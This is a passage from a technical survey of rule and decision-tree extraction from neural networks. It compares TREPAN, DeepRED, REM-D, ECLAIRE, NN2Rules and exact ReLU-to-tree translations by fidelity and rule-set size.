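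Two other experiments in Craven's thesis show that some disagreements between tree and network matter less than others. One network controlled the elevators in a simulated ten-story building by deciding whether a car should stop or continue. TREPAN extracted a tree with four questions that matched about 90% of the network's decisions, including under traffic patterns absent from the data used for extraction. In most of the states where they disagreed, the network had rated stopping and continuing about equally. The other network forecast the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark. The tree matched only about 80% of its up-or-down predictions, but trading on the tree's predictions gave profits and losses close to those from trading on the network's.

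### What a limit on questions leaves open

Craven repeated the four experiments with 10,000 inputs per question and a limit of 31 questions. Fidelity rose on all four problems, most of all on promoters, from 85.7% to 89.1%. The promoter trees grew from 9.2 questions to 11.7, but the number of conditions in them rose from 23.8 to 105.5, so a reader must check about nine DNA positions to answer each question. On protein coding, the trees had one question fewer and almost twice as many conditions. Craven had also changed parts of the algorithm, so the new limits alone can't be credited with the improvement. Still, these trees show that limiting the number of questions doesn't limit their length, so a tree can become harder to read without gaining nodes.

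A larger tree improves fidelity on some problems but not on others. Craven's clearest case of a trade-off is NETtalk, where a network predicts the stress pattern of English words from their spelling and fidelity rises steadily with tree size. On promoters, fidelity hardly improves as the tree grows. Craven's explanation is that those networks give significant weight to many of the 57 positions, a pattern that decision trees describe poorly. The m-of-n tests help considerably, and on promoters a single m-of-n test matched the network better than much larger trees of single-feature tests.

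### Inputs that never occur

Drawing each feature separately ignores the connections between features. If half the patients in a data set are men and 5% are pregnant, independent draws will make 2.5% of the generated patients pregnant men. The network has an output for them, but nothing in its training determined what that output should be. TREPAN may still use some of the tree's questions to describe it, and if the tree's size is limited, each of those takes the place of a question about real patients.

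Generated inputs lowered TREPAN's fidelity in Craven's experiments on diagnosing faults in telephone lines, where many features depend on each other. Its fidelity to a group of twenty networks was 89.3% with generated inputs and above 95% when it used only the training examples, labeled by the networks. Generated inputs clearly helped on heart disease, promoters and NETtalk, and made little difference on protein coding and voting. Craven also tried drawing inputs uniformly, without regard to how common each value is. This did worse on three of the six problems, and much worse on the telephone data.

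He tried to capture some of the connections between features by re-estimating the distributions from the training examples that reach each leaf. A leaf for men should then generate no pregnant patients, but fidelity hardly changed on any of the six problems. He suggested using existing unlabeled examples, such as the many DNA sequences that nobody has yet classified, since TREPAN needs only the network's labels for them.

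### Later methods that treat the model as a black box

In their 1999 working paper *Rule Extraction: Where Do We Go from Here?*, Craven and Shavlik wrote that rule extraction had not had as much impact as it should have. The idea of learning a tree from a model's outputs came back as machine learning spread into medicine and the courts. In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) generate new inputs for each leaf, like TREPAN, but from a better model of the data. They describe the training data as a mixture of clusters, each with its own average and spread for every feature. Features are still independent within a cluster, but the path to a leaf changes each cluster's weight.

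Suppose patients fall into two equally common clusters, with average ages of 30 and 60 and a standard deviation of 10 years in each. At a node that requires age above 50, about 97% of the generated patients come from the older cluster, so their blood pressure and medication also resemble those of older patients. TREPAN's original sampling would still draw blood pressure and medication from the whole population.

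Bastani and colleagues prove that, as the number of generated inputs grows, their tree converges to the one the same greedy procedure would build with unlimited data. This guards against sampling error but doesn't guarantee high fidelity, because the greedy tree of a given size may match the model poorly.

In their experiments, the extracted trees were more faithful than those of CART, a standard tree learner, on every problem, though often by small margins. For classification they measured fidelity by F1 score, which combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of cases that should be flagged that are, so the figures aren't comparable with TREPAN's. For neural networks, the extracted trees scored 0.956 against CART's 0.949 on breast cancer, 0.997 against 0.964 on skin disease and 0.842 against 0.820 on prostate cancer. On one control problem they reported simple agreement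 instead, and the tree matched 81.3% of the model's choices, although the model had only two input features.

They also extracted ten trees from the same model of diabetes risk, a random forest (a group of decision trees that vote), and counted how often two trees had the same question in the same place. The share was 52% with 2,000 generated inputs per question and 67% with 20,000. With an older method, which generates inputs and discards the ones that don't reach the leaf, the shares were only 22% and 25%. Because about a third of the questions differed between extractions even with 20,000 inputs, an auditor who reads one such tree can't assume that each question reflects something definite in the model.

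A tree can still reveal a real problem. The 31-node tree for the diabetes model (15 questions and 16 leaves) rated patients over 50 with high cholesterol as low risk if they had any of several unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. A physician suggested that these patients had recently seen a doctor, who may have advised them on reducing their risk. Bastani and colleagues found the same pattern in the forest itself and in the data, so the extraction had not created it.

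Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, changed the kind of question. Each node of their tree has a weight for every input feature, and an input $x$ goes right with probability

$$p_i(x) = \sigma\left(\beta\,(x \cdot w_i + b_i)\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $w_i$ and $b_i$ are the node's weights and bias, and $\beta$ controls how sharp the decision is. Each leaf holds fixed probabilities for the classes, and the tree's answer comes from the leaf that the input is most likely to reach. The size of the tree is set in advance, and training adjusts all the nodes together, using a blend of the correct answers and the network's predictions as the target.

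On MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, a soft tree eight levels deep reached 94.45% accuracy when it learned from the correct answers alone and 96.76% when it also learned from the network's predictions. The network reached 99.21%. Network predictions also raised soft trees' accuracy from 78.63% to 80.60% on predicting the outcome of Connect Four games and from 78.0% to 81.0% on recognizing letters. The group of networks that supplied the predictions for the letter task reached 95.9%.

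Frosst and Hinton don't report fidelity, but its possible range can be calculated from the accuracies of the tree and the network. On MNIST, the two must agree on between 96.0% and 97.6% of the test images. On letters, they agree on at most 85.1%. Frosst and Hinton intended the tree to replace the network, and write that it imitates the network's input-output function but "works in a completely different way". An explanation of the tree's decision therefore doesn't show how the network reached the same answer.

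These trees are also less readable than their depth suggests. An explanation of one MNIST decision consists of eight questions, each with 784 pixel weights, or 6,272 weights in total. People can view the weights as images, and one from near the bottom of a smaller tree visibly corresponds to the strokes that would turn a 3 into an 8. Averaging over all the leaves would make the tree slightly more accurate, but Frosst and Hinton decided against it because every node would then be part of every explanation.

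Ordinary decision trees also benefit from training on a network's outputs. In *Improving the Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Knowledge Distillation* (2018), trees trained on an MNIST network's raw scores were more accurate at every depth tested than trees trained on the labels. TREPAN is now used mostly as a point of comparison. A simplified version is the baseline in the paper on NN2Rules, a program that translates networks into rules exactly.

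More recent theoretical work questions whether a method should ignore the inside of the network. Learning a decision tree is computationally hard in general, even for a learner that can query any input. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) gives an algorithm that also reads the network's internal activations and extracts a tree in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The result assumes that a weighted sum of activations can recover each path that starts at the root of the tree. A network could give the same answers without meeting this condition.

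## DeepRED and its successors: extracting rules layer by layer

Most decompositional programs of the 1990s could handle only one hidden layer. CRED, which Sato and Tsukimoto published in 2001, kept that limit but no longer treated hidden units as either on or off. In 2016 Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen published *DeepRED*, which extended CRED to any number of hidden layers. They knew of no earlier rule extraction algorithm tested on a deep network. Later methods have mostly tried to keep the rule sets from growing too large.

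### From CRED to DeepRED

CRED runs the training examples through the network and records every hidden unit's output and the network's answer. C4.5 then builds a tree that predicts the answer from the hidden outputs. In one example, the tree's only rule for class 1 requires $h_2 > 0.5$ and $h_1 \le 0.6$. C4.5 picks these cut-offs from the data, so they can lie anywhere in a unit's range, and a tree can split the same range in several places.

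A reader needs rules about inputs, so CRED then translates each term. For $h_2 > 0.5$, it labels every training example by whether the term held, and C4.5 builds a tree that predicts this label from the inputs. In the example, the tree gives three rules for this one term. The term holds if the input $i_0$ is above 0.5, if $i_0$ is lower and a second input $i_1$ has the value a, or if $i_0$ is lower and $i_1$ has the value b. CRED does the same for $h_1 \le 0.6$ and then replaces both terms with the input rules.

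DeepRED adds a round of trees for every extra hidden layer:

1. For one class, C4.5 builds a tree that predicts from the last hidden layer whether the network chooses that class.
2. DeepRED collects every distinct term in the resulting rules. For each, C4.5 builds a tree over the outputs of the layer before.
3. DeepRED repeats step 2 until the trees use only the network's inputs.
4. Starting from the top, it replaces the terms about each layer with the rules about the layer before.
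5. After each replacement, it deletes rules that no input can satisfy, such as one that requires $i_1 < 0.1$ and $i_1 > 0.2$. It also drops redundant terms, such as $i_1 > 0.4$ next to $i_1 > 0.5$.
6. It starts again with the next class.

None of these steps uses the network's weights. DeepRED counts as decompositional because it works from hidden activations, but each tree is a black-box approximation of one stage of the network. The tree is trained only on the activations that the training examples produce, and errors in a lower tree carry over into every rule built on it.

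### How substitution multiplies rules

A small invented network shows what step 4 can do. It has 18 true-or-false inputs and two hidden layers of threshold units. Each hidden unit has three inputs with weights 2, 1 and 1 and a threshold of 2.5, so it fires when its first input and at least one of the other two are on. The first hidden layer has six units, $a_1$ to $a_6$, which each take three of the network's inputs. In the second, $b_1$ takes $a_1$ to $a_3$ and $b_2$ takes $a_4$ to $a_6$. The output unit fires when $b_1$ and $b_2$ are both on.

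If rules may mention hidden units, 17 rules of two terms each describe the whole network, with two for each of the eight hidden units and one for the output. Substitution starts from the output rule, "$b_1$ and $b_2$". Each of these units can be on in two ways (for $b_1$, either $a_1$ and $a_2$, or $a_1$ and $a_3$), so replacing both gives four rules of four terms. Each of those terms can also be true in two ways, so each rule becomes $2^4 = 16$ rules, for a total of 64 rules of eight terms.

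In general, if every term has $r$ rules of its own, one round of substitution turns $R$ rules of $T$ terms into

$$R \times r^{T}$$

rules. $T$ grows as well, which makes the next round worse. A third hidden layer of the same kind would bring the total to $64 \times 2^8 = 16{,}384$ rules of 16 terms, while the version that mentions hidden units would grow from 17 rules to 53.

DeepRED would produce more rules than this, because the paths of a decision tree exclude each other. The second way for $b_1$ to be on becomes "$a_1$ on, $a_2$ off, $a_3$ on", so DeepRED also needs rules for "$a_2$ off". If the trees test the units in that order, the two-layer network needs 144 rules instead of 64. No two units share an input, so no conditions conflict and step 5 can't remove any rules. In ordinary networks units do share inputs, and Zilke and colleagues report that the deletions cut time and memory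 drastically.

### DeepRED on five small networks

Zilke and colleagues tested DeepRED on five networks, limiting each run to 24 hours and 10,000 megabytes of memory. They varied how early C4.5 stops growing a tree, how much of the training data DeepRED uses, and whether a pruning step first removes unimportant inputs.

| Network | Layer sizes, from inputs to outputs | Runs | Finished | Out of memory | Out of time |
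|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| artif-I | 5-10-5-2 | 36 | 11 | 24 | 1 |
| artif-II | 5-10-5-2 | 36 | 23 | 13 | 0 |
| Letter | 16-40-30-26 | 36 | 26 | 10 | 0 |
| MNIST | 784-10-5-2 | 21 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| XOR | 8-8-4-4-2-2-2 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

Of 141 runs, 65 failed, 54 because they ran out of memory and 11 because they ran out of time. Most of the memory failures happened during merging, when the layers nearest the inputs had many intermediate rules. On artif-I, a network with five inputs and 15 hidden units ran out of memory in two thirds of its runs. The timeouts happened on large training sets, which the group's C4.5 program processed slowly.

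The baseline was C4.5 trained on the inputs, with the network's predictions as labels. This simple pedagogical method, unlike TREPAN, generates no new inputs.

The two artificial problems differ in one clause. In artif-I, the answer can depend on whether $x_3 > x_4$ and $x_4 > x_5$, comparisons that single-feature tests handle badly. The best DeepRED rule set beat the baseline on this problem, mainly by being much shorter. Artif-II replaces those comparisons with a threshold, $x_5 > 0.8$, and the baseline did far better on it, with higher fidelity and shorter rules. Zilke and colleagues couldn't explain why the internals of that network misled DeepRED.

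The XOR network determines whether an odd number of its eight inputs are on. The training set contained 150 of the 256 possible inputs. The baseline never did better than guessing on unseen inputs, whereas DeepRED reached 100% fidelity with 128 rules and 1,024 terms, the minimum for conjunctive rules on this problem. With half the training data (29% of all possible inputs), its rules still performed well above chance.

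DeepRED can do this because each local combination has to appear only once in its examples. It can learn a four-input version from just four examples, 0011, 1101, 1000 and 0110, which cover every combination of the first two inputs, of the last two, and of the two partial results. This works when the hidden layers split the problem into pairs. Zilke and colleagues set the network's weights by hand to split it this way, so the result shows what DeepRED can recover from a network with that structure, which training may not produce.

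DeepRED borrows its pruning procedure from an earlier method, RxREN. The procedure leaves out inputs one at a time, least important first, until the network's accuracy has dropped by a set amount (5% or 10%). In every group of runs compared, pruning at 5% gave fewer terms than no pruning. In eight of 13 cases extraction succeeded only with pruning, and on MNIST it never finished without pruning. Fidelity showed no clear downward trend, although the 10% setting lowered it badly on MNIST. A pruned input may still matter to the original network in a few unusual cases, as may the clusters that MofN deletes.

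Raising the share of training data from 10% to 25% improved fidelity, but further increases often lowered it on artif-II and Letter, while the baseline's fidelity more often rose.

### REM-D and the unstable size of the rule sets

Shams, Dimanov and colleagues (2021) applied REM-D, a revised version of DeepRED, to data from 1,980 breast cancer patients in *REM*. The networks predicted one of two tumor types from the activity of about 1,000 genes. *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) lists two changes from DeepRED. REM-D uses C5.0, the faster successor to C4.5, and it saves memory by substituting each set of intermediate rules as soon as it has extracted them. It still substitutes term by term.

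REM-D's rules had 88.4% fidelity to a network that distinguished two tumor types by their appearance under the microscope, with a median of 137 rules across five rounds of cross-validation. For a network that predicted whether a tumor has estrogen receptors, fidelity was 92.6% and the median was 103 rules of about five terms each.

Shams and colleagues call rule sets of this size comprehensible, though that is a generous description of a hundred rules about gene activity. Counting how often each gene appears was still useful. CDH1 was the most common, and among the rules that mention it, nearly 80% of those for lobular tumors set an upper limit on its activity, which fits what biologists already knew about these tumors, while all of those for ductal tumors set a lower limit.

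The size of the rule sets varies widely, which the medians don't show. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues reran REM-D on the estrogen-receptor task with the same network design, they got an average of 1,573 rules, with a standard deviation of 2,936. Those figures could come from four rounds with about 105 rules each and a fifth with about 7,400.

Shams and colleagues had suggested that networks trained from different random starting points differ in how interpretable their hidden layers are. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute the variation to term-by-term substitution instead. Small changes in training data change decision trees a good deal, and substitution multiplies the differences. If each term of an eight-term rule has two rules in one round and three in another, the rule expands to 256 rules in the first and 6,561 in the second.

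### ECLAIRE: replacing whole conditions

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues designed their own method, ECLAIRE, to avoid the multiplication. It treats the hidden layers separately instead of chaining them:

1. For each hidden layer, C5.0 builds a tree that predicts the network's final answer directly from that layer's outputs.
2. ECLAIRE takes the entire "if" part of each resulting rule as one yes-or-no question, and labels every training example with the answer.
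3. C5.0 builds a tree over the inputs for that question. Each path that ends in "yes" becomes a rule for the class.
4. ECLAIRE pools the rules from all the layers. When several rules fire on an input, they vote, and when none fires, the input gets a default answer.

If a rule has two terms, one replaced by $N_1$ input rules and the other by $N_2$, DeepRED and REM-D combine them into $N_1 N_2$ rules. ECLAIRE replaces the rule's whole condition in one step, so the number of rules grows only by addition across different rules. Two rules whose conditions are replaced by $N_1$ and $N_2$ input rules become $N_1 + N_2$ rules in total.

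The number of rules also has an upper limit. A tree can't have more leaves than training examples, so with $N$ examples each layer gives at most $N$ rules, and each of those becomes at most $N$ input rules. A network with $d$ hidden layers therefore yields at most $dN^2$ rules. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues prove that the running time with C5.0 grows no faster than $dN^3m$, where $m$ is the number of units in the widest layer. The method therefore runs in polynomial time, while DeepRED and REM-D take exponential time in the worst case.

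None of this makes the network's function simpler. The 18-input network above still needs 64 conjunctive rules for an exact description. ECLAIRE can stop growing its trees early and give an approximate description, whereas term-by-term substitution has to keep every combination.

The same network shows that the hidden layers may add little. In its last hidden layer, the rule for "yes" is "$b_1$ and $b_2$ are on", which holds exactly when the network answers yes. The labels in step 2 are then the network's answers, so C5.0 receives the same data as a black-box method would. ECLAIRE benefits when a hidden layer splits a class into parts that are easier to describe than the whole. It may also benefit from pooling, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compare to how a random forest averages out the errors of its trees.

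### Fidelity and rule counts side by side

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared four methods on six problems. They used five-fold cross-validation on a laptop and limited each experiment to six hours. DeepRED\* is DeepRED with C5.0 in place of C4.5. The black-box baseline is C5.0 trained on the inputs with the network's predictions as labels. Each cell shows fidelity and the average number of rules.

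| Problem | Hidden layers | Black-box baseline | DeepRED\* | REM-D | ECLAIRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 64, 32, 16 | 53.0%, 1 rule | 88.1%, 9,150 | 88.2%, 3,337 | 91.4%, 87 |
| Estrogen receptors | 128, 16 | 93.0%, 22 | 92.3%, 4,141 | 92.3%, 1,573 | 94.7%, 48 |
| Tumor appearance | 128, 16 | 89.3%, 13 | 89.3%, 599 | 89.4%, 71 | 89.4%, 30 |
| MAGIC | 64, 32, 16 | 85.4%, 58 | 81.0%, 5,143 | 81.1%, 3,617 | 87.4%, 396 |
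| MiniBooNE | 128, 64, 32, 16, 8 | 94.1%, 151 | 86.4%, 263 | 87.3%, 1,183 | 94.6%, 1,485 |
| Letters | 128, 64 | 60.3%, 468 | 4.1%, 16,203 | 4.0%, 13,144 | 55.7%, 1,219 |

MAGIC and MiniBooNE are particle physics data sets with 19,020 and 130,065 examples, respectively. For every method, the group reported the setting that did best on the test data, so all the figures are somewhat optimistic.

ECLAIRE is clearly better than the methods it descends from. It has higher fidelity on five problems and ties with REM-D on tumor appearance, where 91.3% of patients have the same type. It also produces far fewer rules on every problem except MiniBooNE. On MiniBooNE, the older methods finished in time only when the group made C5.0 stop splitting very early, which produced shorter rule sets that fit the network much worse. On Letters, which has 26 possible answers, the older methods did no better than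 guessing.

The black-box baseline is a harder test, and on most of these problems ECLAIRE's fidelity is little better. On MAGIC, ECLAIRE gains two percentage points but uses nearly seven times as many rules. On MiniBooNE, it gains half a point with almost ten times as many rules and about 8,600 total terms, compared with 900. On Letters, it has lower fidelity and more rules. The baseline is also much faster, taking about a minute and a half on MiniBooNE compared with 49 minutes for ECLAIRE.

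XOR is the exception. Each example has ten random numbers between 0 and 1, and the answer depends on whether exactly one of the first two is above 0.5. Splitting on either of those numbers alone leaves both halves evenly mixed, so a greedy tree learner gains nothing from either split, and the baseline produced only a default answer. A hidden layer can separate the two cases "first high, second low" and "first low, second high". Each case is easy to learn separately because a single split rules out half of the examples. ECLAIRE's rules rarely use the eight irrelevant numbers, while a large share of the REM-D and DeepRED\* rules do. An auditor who read those longer rule sets could easily conclude that the network depends on irrelevant features.

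On Letters, the choice of tree learner mattered more than access to the hidden layers. Replacing C5.0 with CART raised the black-box baseline from 60.3% to 85.2%, with 1,094 rules. ECLAIRE with CART reached 85.3% with 3,706 rules, and a version that also treats the inputs as a layer reached 88.8% with about 4,800 rules.

These rule sets can be made much shorter with little loss of fidelity. On MiniBooNE, running ECLAIRE on half the training data halved the number of rules and lowered fidelity by less than half a percentage point. Skipping hidden layers or dropping the least reliable quarter of the intermediate rules also shortened the rule set with little loss. However, the results depend heavily on the minimum number of examples that C5.0 needs before it splits a node, and the group found no systematic way to set it.

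Rule counts also make ECLAIRE look slightly more comprehensible than it is, because it predicts by a vote among all the rules that apply. A reader who finds one rule that applies to a patient still has to find the others and count the votes.

### Keeping the hidden layers in the rules

The 17-rule description of the 18-input network suggests another option, which is to skip substitution entirely. *xDNN(ASP)* (Trieu and Son, 2026) builds trees layer by layer much as DeepRED does, but keeps the intermediate rules. It writes them as an answer set program, a kind of logic program that a solver can use to work out which conclusions follow for a given input.

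For a network with two inputs and hidden layers of four and two units, trained to report whether exactly one input is on, the program has six rules. Written out in words, they are:

- The answer is 0 if unit 0 of the second hidden layer outputs at most −0.372.
- Otherwise the answer is 1.
- That unit outputs at most −0.372 if unit 1 of the first hidden layer outputs at most 0.223.
- It also does so if unit 1 of the first hidden layer outputs more than 0.746.
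- Unit 1 outputs at most 0.223 if both inputs are 0.
- It outputs more than 0.746 if both inputs are 1.

The number of rules grows only in proportion to the size of the network, but the reader has to follow a chain through units that have numbers instead of names. Substitution would be shorter here, since "both inputs are 0" and "both inputs are 1" are enough to describe when the answer is 0. Trieu and Son accept that large programs may be hard to inspect by eye, and suggest using them to count how often each feature or hidden unit appears. On one problem, such a count led them to cut a network from 128 hidden units to 10, which left its accuracy almost unchanged.

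Their tests cover only two synthetic problems, and they don't report how many rules the programs contain. On the ten-feature XOR problem from the ECLAIRE paper, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units was 96.3% accurate and the program 94.0%. On a harder version that depends on three features, the network was 91.9% accurate and the program 83.4%.

Trieu and Son define fidelity by comparing the accuracies of the program and the network, which only set upper and lower limits on how often the two agree. On the harder problem, the program and the network could agree on as many as 91.5% of cases or as few as 75.3%.

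They also found ECLAIRE less stable than its paper suggests. With one network design, it reached 99.5% accuracy in one round of cross-validation and about 65% in another.

### Replacing the network first

In *Bern2Edge*, Gamal El-Din, Zhang and colleagues (2026) aim to run models on small, low-power chips. They get much shorter rule sets by first training a second network, the student, on the original network's outputs. Each of the student's hidden units applies a Bernstein polynomial, a smooth curve that training can reshape, instead of a fixed function such as ReLU.

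The peaks, valleys and bends of each curve, together with an even grid, divide the unit's range into intervals. For a unit in the first hidden layer, each interval is a condition that a weighted sum of input features lies between two limits. The program combines a few such conditions into a rule, keeps rules whose matching examples nearly all get the same answer, and picks a small set that covers most of the data. It also keeps only the largest weights in each sum. Inputs that match no rule go to a separate decision tree at most four levels deep.

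On MAGIC, this gave 44 rules with an average of 1.86 conditions and a fidelity of 91.8%. With a stronger penalty on overlapping rules, it gave 24 rules with a fidelity of 94.6%. Gamal El-Din and colleagues compare these figures with 89.4% for ECLAIRE, apparently by mistake. The ECLAIRE paper reports 89.4% for tumor appearance and 87.4% for MAGIC. The numbers for DeepRED and REM-D are too high for the same reason, so the real gap is wider than reported.

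Comparing rule counts directly would still be misleading, because each condition is a weighted sum of up to three features. The 44 rules therefore contain up to about 245 weights, besides the limits and the fallback tree. That is far fewer than ECLAIRE's roughly 1,500 single-feature terms, but more than a reader would expect from 44 rules.

Another puzzle is that the 24-rule version agrees with the network more often than the 44-rule version but is less accurate (82.8% against 84.4%). Its fidelity may be higher because the score leaves out inputs that go to the fallback tree. On a census data set, the stronger penalty left more people unmatched, and the rules did better on the people they matched.

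For an audit, the method has the same drawback as the retraining of the 1990s, because the rules describe the student, not the original network. Gamal El-Din and colleagues also trained a Bernstein network without an original to imitate and got rule sets of about the same size. They conclude that the compactness comes mainly from the shape of the units. They have also put Bernstein units into a small language model, but expect that rules over its internal features would mean little to a reader.

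Rules that cover only part of the input space help reveal unfamiliar inputs, because those inputs may match no rule. Gamal El-Din and colleagues trained a model on census data to predict income in California, then applied it to Mississippi, Wyoming and West Virginia. The share of people who matched a rule fell from 90.1% to 85.8%, a drop that can be measured without knowing anyone's true income.

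Short rules are also easier to prove things about. On MAGIC, the group allowed each feature to vary by up to 5% of its standard deviation and checked which correct answers could never change. They could prove this for 42.7% of the rules' answers, compared with 16.0% of the student network's. Proofs about the rules don't carry over to the network, and when the group added random noise of the same size, the two gave different answers on 3.6% of the inputs.

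## Translating a network into rules exactly

TREPAN, DeepRED and ECLAIRE all learn trees from examples, so their rules can disagree with the network on inputs unlike those examples. For networks of ReLU units, a program can instead work out the rules from the weights alone, and these rules agree with the network on every possible input.

### One linear function for each region

A ReLU unit is active when the weighted sum of its inputs is positive, and it then outputs that sum. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs 0. Both outputs are linear functions of the unit's inputs, and only the switch between the two states is nonlinear. For a given pattern of active and inactive units, the whole network therefore computes a single linear function of the features.

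Take the two-unit network with $h_1 = \max(0,\,x_1 + x_2)$, $h_2 = \max(0,\,x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ and output $h_1 - 2h_2$ again, but let the features be any numbers. Three rules describe it completely:

- if $x_1 + x_2 \le 0$, both units are inactive and the output is 0;
- if $0 < x_1 + x_2 \le 1$, only $h_1$ is active and the output is $x_1 + x_2$;
- if $x_1 + x_2 > 1$, both are active and the output is $2 - x_1 - x_2$.

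The fourth pattern, with only $h_2$ active, would need a sum that is above 1 and at most 0, so it never occurs.

Larger networks work the same way. With two hidden layers, the output is

$$f(x) = W_3 D_2\left(W_2 D_1\left(W_1 x + b_1\right) + b_2\right) + b_3 ,$$

where the $W$s hold the weights, the $b$s hold the biases, and $D_1$ and $D_2$ are diagonal matrices with a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one. Once $D_1$ and $D_2$ are fixed, the expression multiplies out to one matrix times $x$ plus a constant. The inputs that share a pattern form an activation region, whose borders are linear inequalities, one for each hidden unit. Each region is thus a rule. If the inequalities hold, the output is that region's linear function.

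### NN2Rules

Lal and Mithal (2022), in *NN2Rules*, apply this idea to categorical features, which take one value from a fixed list. The rules can then name values, such as "color is red", instead of stating inequalities. Their example is a network that judges whether a tomato is ripe. It has an input for each color (red $x_1$, yellow $x_2$) and each size (small $y_1$, medium $y_2$, big $y_3$), and the input is 1 if the tomato has that value. Two hidden ReLU units, $n_1$ and $n_2$, have these weights and biases:

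| Hidden unit | Red | Yellow | Small | Medium | Big | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $n_1$ | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | −5 |
| $n_2$ | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | −5 |

The output unit $n_3$ adds the two hidden outputs, subtracts 1 and applies the logistic function.

The network's answer is "ripe" if $n_3$ is at least 0.5, which happens when $n_1 + n_2 - 1$ is at least 0.

An algorithm called LinRule handles the first hidden layer. For $n_1$ it works as follows:

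1. It subtracts each feature's smallest weight from all of that feature's weights and adds it to the bias. This changes nothing, because every tomato has exactly one color and one size. The color weights become 3 and 0, the size weights become 0, 1 and 1, and the bias becomes −3.
2. It looks for combinations of values whose weights add up to at least 3. Red is enough alone. Yellow can reach only 1, so $n_1$ is inactive for every yellow tomato.
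3. It stores each rule with the linear function that applies there. If the color is red, $n_1 = y_2 + y_3$, and if it is yellow, $n_1 = 0$.

For $n_2$, the color weights become 1 and 0, the size weights become 0, 1 and 1, and the bias becomes −1. Red alone is again enough to offset the bias, so $n_2 = y_2 + y_3$ for red tomatoes. For yellow tomatoes, $n_2$ is 0 whatever the size.

NeuronRule handles every later layer. It combines the rules of the units that feed into a unit, drops contradictory combinations such as "red and yellow", adds up the linear functions, and runs LinRule on the sum. For red tomatoes the output unit's sum is $2(y_2 + y_3) - 1$, which is 1 for medium and big tomatoes and −1 for small ones. For yellow tomatoes it is −1. The translation is complete:

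- if the color is red and the size is medium, the tomato is ripe;
- if the color is red and the size is big, the tomato is ripe;
- otherwise it is not.

LinRule takes the features in a fixed order, so if color comes before size, a rule can mention size only if it also mentions color. Two such rules can both hold for the same input only if the shorter one is the beginning of the longer one, and combining them gives the longer one. Combining two lists of $n$ rules therefore gives at most $2n$ rules instead of up to $n^2$, so this step avoids the multiplication that makes DeepRED run out of memory.

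The fixed order also breaks simple rules into many pieces, as Lal and Mithal acknowledge. One of their data sets has nine features, the last of which has two values. If a network used only that feature, one rule would describe its positive predictions, but NN2Rules would produce 54,432, one for each combination of values of the other eight.

### The length of an exact rule set

Lal and Mithal trained networks with hidden layers of six and three units on four public data sets: Adult Income (census data), Contraception (a survey of Indonesian women), Nursery (admission to nursery schools) and Cars (whether a car is acceptable to buyers). They sorted each numerical feature into three bins. The rule counts include only rules for the positive answer, because any input that matches no rule gets the negative one. The shorter list keeps only the rules that apply to at least one training example.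 They measured its fidelity, and that of the TREPAN tree, on test data.

| Data set | Possible inputs | Exact rules | Rules in the shorter list | Fidelity of the shorter list | Fidelity of a simplified TREPAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 108,864 | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 94.9% |
| Contraception | 18,432 | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.6% |
| Nursery | 12,960 | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 98.4% |
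| Cars | 1,728 | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 95.1% |

The Adult Income network has 277 weights and biases, yet its exact translation has 12,802 rules of up to nine terms each. The training data contain 1,793 different combinations of feature values with a positive answer, so a list of those would be about a seventh as long. On Contraception, the exact rule set is six times as long as such a list. Some of this length comes from the fixed feature order rather than the networks, but Lal and Mithal give no figures that separate the two.

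On Adult Income, 12,249 rules, about 96% of the total, apply to no training example, and dropping them lowers fidelity by less than one percentage point. On Nursery and Cars, most rules apply to at least one training example, so the exact list is only slightly longer than the shortened one. Yet on Cars, dropping just 19 rules lowers fidelity by 5.5 points and leaves the list slightly less faithful than the TREPAN tree. Lal and Mithal conclude that users can safely prune the lists, but the Adult Income results support this better than the Cars results do. The shorter lists also match the network less closely on inputs that it gets wrong.

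### Trees that test weighted sums

NN2Rules needs a finite list of possible inputs. With numerical features, an exact translation has to use the regions themselves, and the natural form is a decision tree that asks about one hidden unit at a time. Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass (2020), in *Towards Interpretable ANNs*, describe a program of this kind, EC-DT:

1. The tree asks whether the first unit's sum is positive, then the second's, and so on through the first hidden layer.
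2. On each branch, the program sets the outgoing weights of the inactive units to zero.
3. It multiplies the remaining weights together to express the sums in the next layer directly in terms of the features. These questions therefore differ from branch to branch.
4. After the last hidden layer, each leaf gets the linear function that produces the output.
5. The program deletes paths whose conditions contradict each other.

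For a network with $n$ hidden units, the tree has depth $n$ and up to $2^n$ leaves. Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, gives the same construction for convolutional and recurrent networks, and *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) contains a formal proof for every feedforward ReLU network. Aytekin claims the result for any activation function, but notes that the tree needs infinitely many branches for a smooth one such as the logistic function.

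His smallest example shows how useful an exact tree can be. He trained a network with two hidden layers of two units each to compute $x^2$ from 5,000 values of $x$ between −2.5 and 2.5. The units are leaky ReLUs, which multiply a negative sum by 0.3 instead of replacing it with 0. The tree has 16 leaves, and five remain after he removes the impossible paths:

| Input | Network's output |
|---|---|
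| below −1.16 | $-3.67x - 3.22$ |
| −1.16 to 0.11 | $-1.00x - 0.12$ |
| 0.11 to 0.32 | $2.37x - 0.50$ |
| 0.32 to 1 | $0.55x + 0.09$ |
| above 1 | $3.47x - 2.83$ |

The rules show that the network does not reproduce the symmetry of $x^2$ around zero. They also show that its output above 1 is a straight line, which gives about 32 for $x = 10$ instead of 100.

This works because there is only one feature, so every condition reduces to a cut-off. Aytekin's next network has two features and separates two crescent-shaped groups of points. Its tree tests conditions such as whether $-0.98x - 0.49y + 0.95$ is positive, and it stores 39 numbers, compared with 15 for the network.

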